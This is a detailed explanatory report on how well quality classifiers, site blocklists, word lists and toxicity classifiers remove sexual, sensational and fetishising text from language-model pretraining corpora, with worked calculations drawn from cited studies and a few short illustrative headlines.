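The classifier averages the values of a page's words, then converts the result to a probability. Suppose the words of the crime story average 0.5 and those of the teaser links average −1.5. With 1,000 words of story and 100 words of teasers, the page's average is (1,000 × 0.5 − 100 × 1.5) / 1,100 = 0.32. This converts to a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the story alone. The links would change whether the page passes the filter only if it was already close to the cutoff.

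Some developers combine several judgements into one score, but pages with sensational or sexualised content can still score high. Godey and colleagues had a Llama model rate pages as low, medium or high quality on six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar and language, depth, and usefulness. Lurid writing might do badly on accuracy if it exaggerates. Otherwise, the only criterion that seems relevant is grammar and language, which includes whether the language is appropriate for the intended audience, and erotica usually meets that standard.

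*RefinedGAW* (2026), a paper on a dataset of German academic web pages, scores pages from 0 to 132 on seven of the 18 properties that the models of Idahl and colleagues label. Content quality, educational value, reasoning and freedom from commercial bias count double, while information density, completeness and the ratio of content to navigation count once. The score deliberately leaves out content safety, although the same models label it, so a page could have the worst possible safety label and still get all 132 points.

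The weights add up to 11, so each unit of weight counts for 12 points. If the levels of each property are evenly spaced, an otherwise perfect page loses 6 points when a strip of teaser links moves it down one level for commercial bias, and another 3 if it also drops one level for the ratio of content to navigation. It still scores 123 out of 132. *RefinedGAW* describes the score as a convenience for sorting pages, and an academic collection presumably contains few sexual teasers anyway. But in any weighted sum, high marks on some properties can offset low marks on others, and adding a safety term with a small weight wouldn't change much.

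Idahl and colleagues object to single scores for a similar reason. They point out that a page can do well on educational value while containing heavy commercial bias or personal information, and one number can't show this. They keep the labels separate so that developers can set a condition on each, such as requiring both good reasoning and little commercial bias. A separate safety condition can reject a page no matter how good the rest of it is, but if safety is only one term in a sum, the other scores may outweigh it.

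Some pages also get in because the classifier mislabels them. Godey and colleagues compared their small classifier's labels with Llama's on a set of test pages. Of the 1,462 pages that Llama rated low, the classifier rated 77, or about 5%, as high.

### Text that the classifier never sees

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that the embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier can process at most 512 tokens. That is roughly 400 English words. The classifier scores only the beginning of a longer page, and the pipeline keeps or drops the whole page based on that score. Godey and colleagues also cut pages to 512 tokens, so that they could process 6.5 billion English documents in a reasonable time.

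The invented crime story has twenty paragraphs, and the teaser links come after the last one. Unless the paragraphs are very short, the links fall after the 512th token and can't affect the score. Similarly, if a 5,000-word story opens with a train journey and turns pornographic halfway through, only the opening is scored.

The limit can also lower the scores of lurid pages. Sensational writers tend to put the most shocking material in the headline and opening lines, which affect the score most, and a sober account further down can't make up for it. So the limit probably matters most for comment sections, link strips and long fiction. There seems to be no published count of how much sexual text lies beyond the cutoff in any corpus.

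This problem is easier to fix than the others. The DCLM classifier has no length limit, since it averages over all the words. The models of Idahl and colleagues can process up to 64,000 tokens, enough for nearly any web page, but they need more compute.

### How much flagged text survives

Quality filters have sometimes served as a safety measure. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026, AAAI) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful content out of training data, including quality filtering. The paper also tests whether quality filtering works for this purpose.

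They took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages, and picked out the sentences that name a person with an entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. They ran two word lists and three toxicity classifiers over these sentences and treated every flagged sentence as harmful. Then they built two likeness classifiers in the style of GPT-3's, each trained on 50,000 good pages and 50,000 random ones. One used Wikipedia as its reference set and the other used OpenWebText.

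| Reference set | Sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

Both filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences in general. With OpenWebText, the filter kept 69.3% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter (0.693 / 0.55 = 1.26). If 30 of every 1,000 sentences were flagged before filtering, about 21 of the remaining 550 would be flagged, or 3.8% instead of 3%. With Wikipedia, the filter kept 90.5% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, so the share rose by about 6%.

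The published paper gives 93.5% for the Wikipedia filter in its text but 90.5% in its table. The higher figure would make the factor 1.10. With either figure, these filters removed a smaller proportion of the flagged sentences than of the rest.

Some of the flagged sentences were certainly harmless. The five most frequent matches for one word list included "married to", a phrase to be expected in biographies, which a classifier trained on Wikipedia will naturally keep. However, that list flagged relatively little. The other list, the one used for C4, flagged several times as much, and its most frequent matches were sexual words. These include "sex", which can also appear in a sentence about a medical study or a marriage law. The experiment is therefore better evidence that likeness filters don't remove sentences with sexual vocabulary than that they don't remove harmful ones.

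The experiment was also restricted to named people with a Wikidata entry, who are likely to appear in news, reviews and profiles, and much less likely to appear in the keyword spam of pornographic sites. It therefore leaves out most of the text on which quality filters work best. This may be why the result differs so much from that of Luccioni and Viviano, whose filter removed nearly all of the pages with ten or more sexual terms. The invented crime story and the tennis player's profile, with its two paragraphs about her legs, are much closer to what Stranisci and Hardmeier tested.

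### What quality filters do remove

There is good evidence that quality filtering removes some adult content. *Fanar*, the Arabic platform, found adult content among its low-scoring pages and dropped every page with an educational score of 0 or 1, about 20% of the data. It doesn't report how much of this was adult content, or how much adult content remained in the pages it kept.

Filters for image data also let some sexually explicit text through. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined CommonPool, a large collection of web images with captions. Its usual filter keeps an image if the caption matches it well according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. In a sample of about 4,000 texts, the researchers found 211 sexually explicit ones, and only 11 of these passed the filter, even though CLIP wasn't trained to detect such text. But the filter discards most of the collection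 anyway, and the researchers estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit texts in the full collection would pass.

Figures from Wettig and colleagues allow a comparison of web text above and below the cutoff. Their corpus contains about 2.2 billion tokens of adult content. The educational classifier selected almost none of it, so nearly all of it is among the 170 billion tokens the classifier rejected. The same calculation works for the DCLM classifier and for the flagged sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study. In the table, 1 is the rate in the collection before filtering.

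| Classifier and material | Rate above the cutoff | Rate below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Educational, adult content | under 0.05 | 1.2 |
| DCLM, adult content | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia likeness, flagged sentences | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| OpenWebText likeness, flagged sentences | 1.26 | 0.68 |

Only the educational classifier has much less of the material above its cutoff than below it. The three likeness classifiers all have somewhat more of it above the cutoff than below.

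The difference probably comes from how much each score depends on subject matter. Wettig and colleagues built a training set with the same mix of topics and formats as the educational classifier's selection, but without using its scores to choose individual pages. Models trained on this set showed up to 84% of the improvement that the real filter produced, so the educational score largely filters by subject. Penedo and colleagues likewise found more pages on education and history in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, and fewer on business and entertainment. Pornography is far from any school subject, so the educational filter removes it.

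Copying the mix of topics and formats that the DCLM classifier selects worked considerably less well, which suggests that it relies more on other features of a page. It does not select by subject strongly enough to exclude pornography.

A topic filter does not remove a page whose topic is acceptable. A history page can dwell on the details of a massacre, and a health page can link to pictures of actresses in swimwear. The rates of adult content in the table do not count such pages, because Wettig and colleagues labelled each page only with its main topic.

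Idahl and colleagues have published labels that would allow a better comparison. Anyone with enough storage could count how many pages with high educational value have a poor safety label.

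## What do site blocklists, word lists and toxicity classifiers miss?

Site blocklists miss sexual material on ordinary websites, word lists miss text that avoids the listed words, and toxicity classifiers do badly on text unlike the short comments most of them were trained on. In a test on 491 web pages, the best-known toxicity classifier missed about half the pages that experts had labelled toxic.

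Most of what is known about these filters comes from open corpora. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention any method for keeping harmful text out of the training data.

### Site blocklists

The usual site blocklist is UT1, which comes from Toulouse and is used by FineWeb. Schools use it to control what pupils can open on their networks. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated programs contribute addresses, and the maintainer updates the list two or three times a week. Developers still rely on it, including Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), who used it in *From Data to Device* to build ELMOD, a small German language model for phones.

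Looking up a page's address in a blocklist takes very little computation, because the pipeline doesn't have to extract or analyse any text. It also works well on dedicated pornography sites, where nearly every page is pornographic.

The most detailed account of what UT1 removes is in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier corpus whose address filter FineWeb adopted. The list matched 6.04 million of the 832 million pages checked, or 0.73%. Mendu and colleagues found toxic sexual material on 2.2% of raw Common Crawl pages, so the list would have found at most a third of it (0.73 / 2.2 = 0.33), even if every match had been pornographic. The two samples differ, so this is only a rough guide.

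Some of the matches were not pornographic. The developers inspected every address that the list had matched more than 4,000 times and found pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. There were fewer than 100 such domains, but each had thousands of pages, so they made up a significant part of what the list removed. The developers took them off the list.

That was reasonable, because the alternative was to lose every page on those sites. But celebrity news sites and personal blogs are also likely to contain leering profiles and amateur erotica, and after the correction the filter lets all of it through. UT1 has a category for websites with some adult content, but it had only 153 entries, compared with 4,516,478 in the main adult category. Because the filter accepts or rejects whole sites, it can't keep a tabloid's election results and remove its swimwear galleries.

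New pornography sites also pass until someone adds them. The RefinedWeb developers partly closed this gap by searching the addresses themselves for telltale words, at three levels of strictness:

- The most explicit terms ban an address wherever they appear, even inside a longer word.
- Less distinctive terms count only as whole words.
- Ambiguous terms, which might appear in the address of a medical or legal page, ban it only if at least two of them match.

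The word list for site names excludes short strings that also occur in harmless words such as "Massachusetts". It catches a new site with an obvious name, but a new site with a neutral name passes both the word list and the site blocklist.

Gold and colleagues describe a pipeline that applies the UT1 blocklist after rules on language and form. In one Common Crawl snapshot, 3.7 million German pages passed those rules, and UT1 then removed 1.1% of them. That figure covers advertising, malware and fake news as well as pornography.

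### Word lists

The standard word list, which C4 used, has the unusually frank title "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

Mendu and colleagues write that FineWeb also filters by hateful and sexual keywords, and link to this list, but that appears to be a mistake. Penedo and colleagues took only C4's rules about form, and they mention its word list only when describing how C4 was made. FineWeb does search web addresses for banned words, which may explain the confusion.

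The mistake matters because comparing C4 with FineWeb gives a rough idea of what a word list does. The list probably explains why C4 has a smaller share of toxic sexual pages.

C4's word list also seems to remove harmless pages about sex. Mendu and colleagues measured the share of topical pages, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, for five kinds of harm. Between Common Crawl and C4, that share roughly doubled for four of them but stayed at 0.5% for sexual content. In FineWeb, which has no word list, the share for sexual content rose to 1.4%. The pages missing from C4 are probably about sexual health, consent and similar subjects, because it is hard to write about contraception without using a word from the list. The RefinedWeb developers cited the loss of medical and legal pages as a reason not to filter page text at all.

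Many listed words also have innocent meanings. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024) reports that one common insult always referred to female dogs or other animals in a collection of historical newspapers.

A word list misses text that is suggestive but not explicit. The tennis profile with two paragraphs about the player's legs passes, and so does a headline about "jaw-dropping" beach photos. Adding "legs" or "beach" to the list would remove a large part of the web. Spelling variants are a smaller problem, because someone can add them to the list once they are known.

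The choice of list also determines which kind of harm a filter can detect. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, the most frequent matches for C4's list were sexual, while those for a list of hate-speech terms mostly concerned race and misogyny. A page can describe women of one ethnicity as obedient and exotic without containing a word from either list.

To avoid removing pages for one stray word, Gold and colleagues drop a page only if more than 0.5% of its words are on the German or English list. In the snapshot above, this filter removed 0.9% of the pages that had passed the blocklist. It keeps the contraception article, but it also allows more explicit language on longer pages. A 200-word page can contain one listed word, while a 5,000-word story can contain 25, enough for a graphic sex scene.

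### Finding pages that resemble pornography

A word list treats each word separately, but adult pages also have characteristic phrases. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) used these phrases to detect adult pages by reversing the perplexity filter described earlier. They trained the language model on adult pages instead of good text, and flagged the pages it predicted well.

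If the model gives the successive words of a page the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each word in a text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10 on that text, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A model trained on pornography should have low perplexity on other pornography and high perplexity on a recipe.

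The team trained the model on 23,702 English pages labelled "adult" by UT1, taken from OSCAR, a corpus made from Common Crawl. The model only counts how often short sequences of words occur, so it can process a gigabyte of text in about 50 seconds. The team then chose a perplexity threshold of 13.51, which best separated adult pages from clean text.

This gave an F1 score of 99% on the test set, but the test was easy. The clean examples came from sources such as Wikipedia, video subtitles and company emails, so the test did not measure whether the filter could distinguish adult web pages from ordinary ones. The adult examples may also have been too easy. In the set used to choose the threshold, no adult page had a perplexity above 4.22, and a model that counts word sequences seldom predicts unfamiliar text so well. Many of those pages probably repeated training pages almost word for word,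 as pages on sites built from templates do.

The results on ordinary OSCAR files support this suspicion. The filter found all 28 pages labelled adult in a file that had supplied some of its training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had not. (The paper's table seems to swap the columns for false alarms and misses, so these figures follow its text.) Jansen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the model learned only the kind of adult content in the first 900 files.

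The filter also flagged 1,225 pages in the second file that UT1 had not labelled. Jansen and colleagues count these as newly found harmful pages, partly because flagging about 1% of pages in total is realistic, but a realistic total doesn't show that the filter flagged the right pages.

With more varied training data, the method could probably find pornography that copies or closely resembles known examples, even on sites that aren't on any blocklist yet. It is much less promising for racy journalism. A gossip story about an actress has the same vocabulary and sentence structure as other gossip stories, so a model trained on pornography will predict its text poorly and the filter will keep the page.

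### Toxicity classifiers and short comments

Jansen and colleagues turned to perplexity because ordinary classifiers had failed on web pages. They had trained several on tweets labelled for hate speech and bullying. Two of these scored 89% and 91% on other tweets but flagged an implausible 75% and 79% of the web pages in a gigabyte of OSCAR as harmful.

They tried again with about 3,300 adult web pages and a similar number of clean texts. This classifier also scored 91% on its test set and flagged 65% of OSCAR. The team thought the first classifier failed because tweets and web pages are structured differently. The second failure probably has a similar cause. None of the clean texts were ordinary web pages, so the classifier could do well in training just by recognising web pages.

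Perspective, the toxicity classifier that researchers have used most, has a milder form of this problem. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It classes a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that others will probably leave the conversation. This definition suits comment sections, but it doesn't cover erotica that isn't rude to anyone, or sensational crime stories, which are meant to keep people reading.

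*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. It reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, roughly 80 English words, a limit that the published documentation omits. Anyone who submitted whole web pages therefore received scores for only the headline and opening sentences.

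Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A filter with a fixed threshold could therefore have removed different pages from one year to the next. The service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which nobody will be able to rerun the older studies. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can still study them.

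### A test on whole web pages

In the most relevant comparison, Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4 Omni to pick out about 50,000 possibly harmful pages from a million. They then chose 491 pages covering all five kinds of harm, along with some unrelated ones. Two experts labelled each page and discussed their disagreements.

Perspective limits the length of its input, so the team split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score for the page. They compared this with TTP, the long prompt they wrote for GPT-4 Omni and also used to produce the corpus-wide percentages given earlier. They also tested both on a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI.

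| Filter | Web pages: precision | Web pages: recall | Short texts: precision | Short texts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| TTP with GPT-4 Omni | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Perspective's low recall is only partly due to page length, because it was hardly better on short texts. Another reason is that the web test covers things Perspective was never meant to detect. By the paper's counts, 83 of the 167 toxic labels are for misinformation and similar ideological harm, illegal activities or self-harm. Perspective's recall for sexual pages could therefore be considerably higher than the overall 0.51.

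TTP's figures may somewhat overstate its performance, because Mendu and colleagues refined the prompt step by step to improve its results on this evaluation set, an advantage Perspective lacked. The prompt's recall also depends heavily on the model. It was 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 and only 0.03 with a small version of DeepSeek's R1. All of these models are now old, and a current one might well do better than GPT-4 Omni did, but someone would have to adjust the prompt and test it again.

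Running a large model on every page of a corpus is expensive, so the team trained a small one, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 pages that TTP had labelled. Measured against TTP's labels, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. These scores are slightly higher than TTP's own, but TTP was measured against experts' labels. If HarmFormer finds 81% of the toxic pages that TTP finds, and TTP finds 79% of those that experts find, then HarmFormer finds about 64% of the experts' pages (0.81 × 0.79), plus any that it catches and TTP misses. On the short texts, which had independent labels, it did worse than TTP, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84.

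### Classifiers disagree with each other

A developer's choice of toxicity classifier affects what gets removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers on the same web sentences about named people. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier built with FastText, a simple and fast text-classification program, flagged 2,649.

Perspective flagged the fewest sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of them. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% (about 950) of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Together, these two classifiers flagged about 3,860 different sentences and disagreed on roughly 2,900 of them. In each disagreement, either one classifier missed a harmful sentence or the other flagged a harmless one.

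Some disagreement is to be expected because the classifiers have different targets. Profanity-check looks for swearing, while Stranisci and Hardmeier used the FastText classifier to look for hate speech. The studies also used different thresholds. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a sentence as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.8 or above, whereas Mendu and colleagues used 0.4, and a lower threshold would have flagged more. Yet developers have used both profanity-check and the FastText classifier for "toxicity filtering", the first on the Pile and the second on Dolma, a more recent open corpus. The two filters probably removed quite different sentences.

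Neither classifier has a category for a respectful-sounding profile that dwells on someone's body. When Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on historical texts, they found that it relied on rather superficial signs, giving higher scores to text with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army".

### One bad line on a long page

Because these filters keep or drop whole pages, they are a poor fit for the crime story with sexual teasers underneath.

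Suppose the page is split into 13 pieces of 500 characters. A classifier scores each of the 12 story pieces at 0.1 and the piece with the teasers at 0.7, and the filter removes pages that average above 0.4. This page averages (12 × 0.1 + 0.7) / 13 = 0.15, compared with 0.1 without the teasers, so it stays in the training data with the teasers included.

If the filter uses the highest score instead, as Mendu and colleagues did with Perspective, the page scores 0.7 and is removed, along with its twelve pieces of acceptable reporting. This rule is most likely to wrongly remove long pages, because each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will drop a harmless page of 13 pieces with probability 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. For a page of 130 pieces, about the length of a long magazine article or a short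 story, the probability is 73%. Deleting single lines avoids this choice but has other drawbacks.

The example also assumes that the classifier detects the teasers. A line like "See what she wore to the beach" is neither rude nor explicit, so a score of 0.7 would be surprising. HarmFormer might never process the line, since its limit is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 English words, and the links come after the story.

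Doubling that limit from 512 tokens raised the F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.85. The score measures how well the classifier judges whether a whole page is toxic, so the small gain doesn't show that the rest of a page rarely matters. The experts also labelled whole pages. A respectable article with a sexual teaser below it would probably count as harmless in both tests, so missing the teaser wouldn't lower a filter's recall.

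### What the percentages mean for a million pages

TTP labels about 39,000 of every million FineWeb pages as toxic in some way. If that number is right, a filter with Perspective's recall of 0.51 would leave about 19,100 of them in the corpus (39,000 × 0.49), and one with TTP's recall of 0.79 would leave about 8,200. In a corpus with billions of pages, even the lower rate adds up to tens of millions of toxic pages.

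Precision is harder to carry over from a test to the web. Up to a third of the 491 test pages were toxic, compared with about 4% of FineWeb. When harmful pages are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means many pages are wrongly flagged, because so many are harmless.

If *p* is the share of pages that are toxic, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless pages that the filter wrongly flags, then

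precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the test contained 167 toxic pages, the highest possible number, Perspective found about 85 of them and wrongly flagged about 21 of the other 324 pages, so its false positive rate, *f*, is 6.5%. At these rates, it would flag 19,900 toxic and 62,300 harmless pages in a million from FineWeb, and its precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.24.

Precision on the web is probably higher than 0.24. Mendu and colleagues chose most of the test pages because they touched on a harmful subject, and a page on an ordinary subject, such as garden furniture, is much easier to classify correctly. If harmless pages on the web were wrongly flagged only a tenth as often as those in the test, precision would be 0.76.

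The 39,000 figure has the same problem, because it is a count of pages TTP flagged, not a count by experts. If TTP has a recall of 0.79 and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, about 9,600 of the flagged pages would be harmless, and the million pages would contain about 37,200 toxic ones. If it wrongly flags 2%, half of the flagged pages would be harmless, and the million would contain only about 24,700 toxic ones. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for random web pages, so we cannot tell which estimate is closer.

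## Why are lurid news and fetishising descriptions hard to filter?

A lurid crime report or a leering profile may contain only ordinary words and true statements. It is objectionable because of the details the writer chose and how much space they get. To detect this, a filter would have to identify what a more restrained writer would have left out, and most filters aren't designed to do that.

### Sensational subjects and sensational wording

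Journalism researchers once defined sensationalism by subject, so crime and disaster stories counted as sensational however reporters covered them. Later work separated a story's content from its form, meaning its style and presentation, as Khawar and Boukes explain in *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)* (2025). A topic classifier can find crime stories, but it cannot distinguish a lurid court report from a sober one because they differ only in form.

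Khawar and Boukes looked for ten features of sensational form in 1,440 tweets by American news outlets. One was forward reference, which uses wording such as "This is why..." to hold back the point until the reader clicks. At least one feature appeared in 36% of tweets from two traditional newspapers, the *L.A. Times* and *USA Today*, and in 52% of those from BuzzFeed and the *Huffington Post*, which began online. These shares overstate sensationalism, because the most common feature was an attached photo, video or animation.

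Software then searched 25,600 tweets from the same accounts for the same features. The agreement score in the table is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

| Feature | Agreement between people | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 1.00 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Question | 0.85 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Slang | 0.74 | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Hyperbole | 0.69 | 10.0% | 2.7% |

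Software is good at detecting features marked by a fixed sign, such as a question mark. It misses most hyperbole, because "incredible" may be an exaggeration in one story and a fair description in another. People also agree least about what counts as hyperbole.

### Why respectable sites publish so much of it

Publishers have a financial reason to make news lurid. Upworthy, a website known for viral headlines, used to show random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering more than 53,000 headlines. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

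These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add roughly 32 clicks for every 100,000 times a headline appears (100,000 × 0.0139 × 0.023). The gain is small, but a publisher can repeat it with every story at no extra cost. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", so the study is better evidence that gloomy headlines attract clicks than that gory ones do.

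It is less clear whether sensationalism itself attracts readers. According to the European Journalism Observatory's *When a dog bites a man, that is not news*, earlier studies found that news organisations turn to sensationalism under commercial pressure, but there was little evidence that it wins them an audience. Khawar and Boukes found that tweets with more sensational features got more likes, but those with hyperbole or forward reference got fewer.

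*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. Headlines became more like Upworthy's over that time: they grew longer and more negative, and used more pronouns and question words. Full sentences also replaced many of the clipped phrases that newspapers used to print.

Nickl and colleagues found little difference in clickbait-style headlines between outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality, though they left out the two lowest categories of the rating they used, so the worst sites may differ. A filter that dropped every page with such a headline would therefore remove a lot of serious journalism, and a list of reputable newspapers wouldn't help much either.

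### One crime, three headlines

Suppose three newspapers cover the invented murder trial under different headlines.

| Headline | What a filter could detect |
|---|---|
| Man convicted of murdering neighbour in her flat | The word "murdering" and the topic of crime |
| SHOCKING: You won't believe what police found in this quiet man's flat!!! | Capitals, repeated exclamation marks, hyperbole and a forward reference |
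| Blonde nurse, 24, was alone in her nightdress when neighbour knocked | Very little |

A list of violent words would flag only the plain headline, which nobody would object to. A clickbait detector would flag the one in capitals. The nightdress headline would pass both checks, although it is arguably the worst of the three because it prompts readers to picture a murdered woman undressed.

Every detail in a lurid crime report could come from the court record. A filter can't simply ban "blonde", "nurse" or "nightdress", because these words appear on many harmless pages. Banning the combination could also remove legitimate reports of trials in which the victim's clothing is evidence. Whether a detail informs the reader depends on the case, but the filter can only use the text of the page.

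A current language model would probably recognise that the headline sexualises a victim if someone asked it. But sexualising victims isn't a criterion in the instructions for rating educational value or in the definitions behind most toxicity classifiers.

### Reports of harm and promotion of harm

Mendu and colleagues did ask a more relevant question, which was whether a page promotes harm or only discusses it. Their results differ greatly between kinds of harm. The F1 scores below combine precision *P* and recall *R* as

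F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The result lies closer to the lower of the two, so a filter can't get a high F1 score just by flagging everything.

| Filter and type of toxic page | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP, sexual | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| TTP, hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| HarmFormer, sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| HarmFormer, hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

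(The printed F1 of 0.91 is slightly too high for its precision and recall, which give 0.90.)

HarmFormer imitates TTP, so its errors compound TTP's. It would find about 77% of the toxic sexual pages that experts find (0.87 × 0.88), but only about 27% of the hateful or violent ones (0.61 × 0.44). Any pages that HarmFormer catches and TTP misses would add to these figures. The estimates are rough because the experts' test set had only 41 toxic sexual pages and 43 toxic hateful or violent ones.

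A page about contraception mostly doesn't share pornography's vocabulary. But a racist speech and a newspaper report that quotes it at length may share most of their words. The difference is in a few phrases, such as "he told the rally", or in a condemnation near the end. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were reporting pages like this. TTP also makes mistakes on reporting pages, so in some of these cases HarmFormer may have been right and the label wrong.

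Fixing these errors wouldn't remove lurid news. Mendu and colleagues want to keep neutral accounts of violence because they think models need to learn about such subjects, and their labels don't depend on how gory an account is. Without these errors, HarmFormer would always keep the gruesome report, which the current version sometimes drops by mistake.

The nightdress headline is a harder case. Mendu and colleagues count racy descriptions that sexualise people as toxic sexual content, so a page full of such details might qualify. However, they report only one score, 0.91, for all toxic sexual pages. The score for racy descriptions alone could be much lower, since explicit pornography is easier to recognise.

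### Compliments that sexualise a group

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes sexual objectification as reducing people to their bodies, sexual body parts or sexual functions. Fetishising language reduces a whole group in this way, often in polite wording.

In a hotel brochure, the phrase "gentle, graceful and eager to please" describes the staff. When a dating site uses it to describe the women of one country, it presents millions of people as a single type and makes their nationality the reason to want them. An advertisement that recommends women over sixty as "the most grateful company" does the same with age. None of these words is sexual, so a reader has to infer the meaning from the kind of site and from who is supposed to be pleased.

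A word list does not catch fetishising descriptions phrased as compliments, and a classifier trained on insults will probably give them a low score. A rule against naming a nationality next to flattering adjectives would remove a lot of travel writing, as well as essays that criticise the stereotype, because they have to quote it.

Studies of sexism give some idea of how well people and models detect this sort of language. For *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026), trained experts labelled 828 short Spanish videos. One of their categories was objectification, which includes judging women by their looks. An example from the guidelines is the claim that a man will love any woman who is feminine, attractive and fertile, which contains no rude words.

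Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for whether a full video was sexist. It ranged from −0.01 to 0.49 for objectification, so one team agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Language models had the same difficulty. The best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with access to images, correctly identified whether a video was sexist about 84% to 86% of the time. For detecting objectification, most models had F1 scores below 0.30 on TikTok and BitChute videos, and only a few reached about 0.50 on YouTube videos.

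These results may make the task look harder than it is. The models date from early 2025 or before. Objectification was rare in the videos, and kappa can be low for a rare label even if people agree on nearly every item. Some of the failures were also visual, such as when a speaker gave advice on confidence while the video showed sexualised pictures of women. A text corpus would contain only the advice.

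### Small classifiers and large models make opposite mistakes

In a newer, text-only study, *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged which comments were sexist. The study then compared small classifiers trained on these labels with GPT-5.6 Terra, a large OpenAI model given the same definition of sexism and some examples.

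The better small classifier averaged an F1 of 0.77 over sexist and harmless comments, close to GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.80, but the two models made opposite kinds of errors.

Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 73 sexist comments that the small classifiers missed and the large model caught. In 21 of them, a generalisation about women was buried in a longer story, and another 20 told women what their role was or praised them for fitting it. Both patterns are common in fetishising text, which may be only one flattering line in a long profile.

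GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments. Of 89 that it flagged and the small classifiers didn't, 35 were religious advice about dress or modesty, and 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. A developer who filtered with it instead of the small classifiers would miss less sexist text but remove more of a religious community's ordinary conversation.

Arabic comments are very different from English dating sites, so the exact numbers won't carry over. The pattern probably will, because small classifiers rely more on wording they have seen before, and polite sexism has little distinctive wording.

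### People don't agree on where it starts

The three annotators in the Arabic study disagreed on 34% of the comments, even though each got at least 95% of the clear test items right. The share of comments that count as sexist therefore depends on how many annotators must label a comment sexist.

| Rule | Comments that count as sexist |
|---|---|
| All three annotators object | 24.3% |
| At least two object | 42.3% |
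| At least one objects | 58.4% |

(Bazaid and Zubiaga deliberately included many likely sexist comments, so these aren't shares of YouTube as a whole.)

The small classifiers and GPT-5.6 Terra also disagreed with the majority label more often on the disputed comments (30% to 45%) than on those where all three annotators agreed (9% to 23%). The disagreements on disputed comments may not all be mistakes, because each time one native speaker had given the same answer as the model.

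The range is even wider in a larger group. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the labels of 348 people who judged English tweets. One person called 10.5% of their tweets sexist, and another 93.0%. Different groups judged different tweets, which explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Better instructions would help somewhat. They could specify, for instance, whether a remark about a player's legs counts if the article is about her injury, but not how many such remarks make a profile leering.

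### A threshold is a choice

Image filters clearly show the lack of a natural boundary between safe and unsafe content. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 103.8 million pictures for training image generators. They ran three detectors for sexual or otherwise unsafe images, two of which score each picture instead of giving a yes or no.

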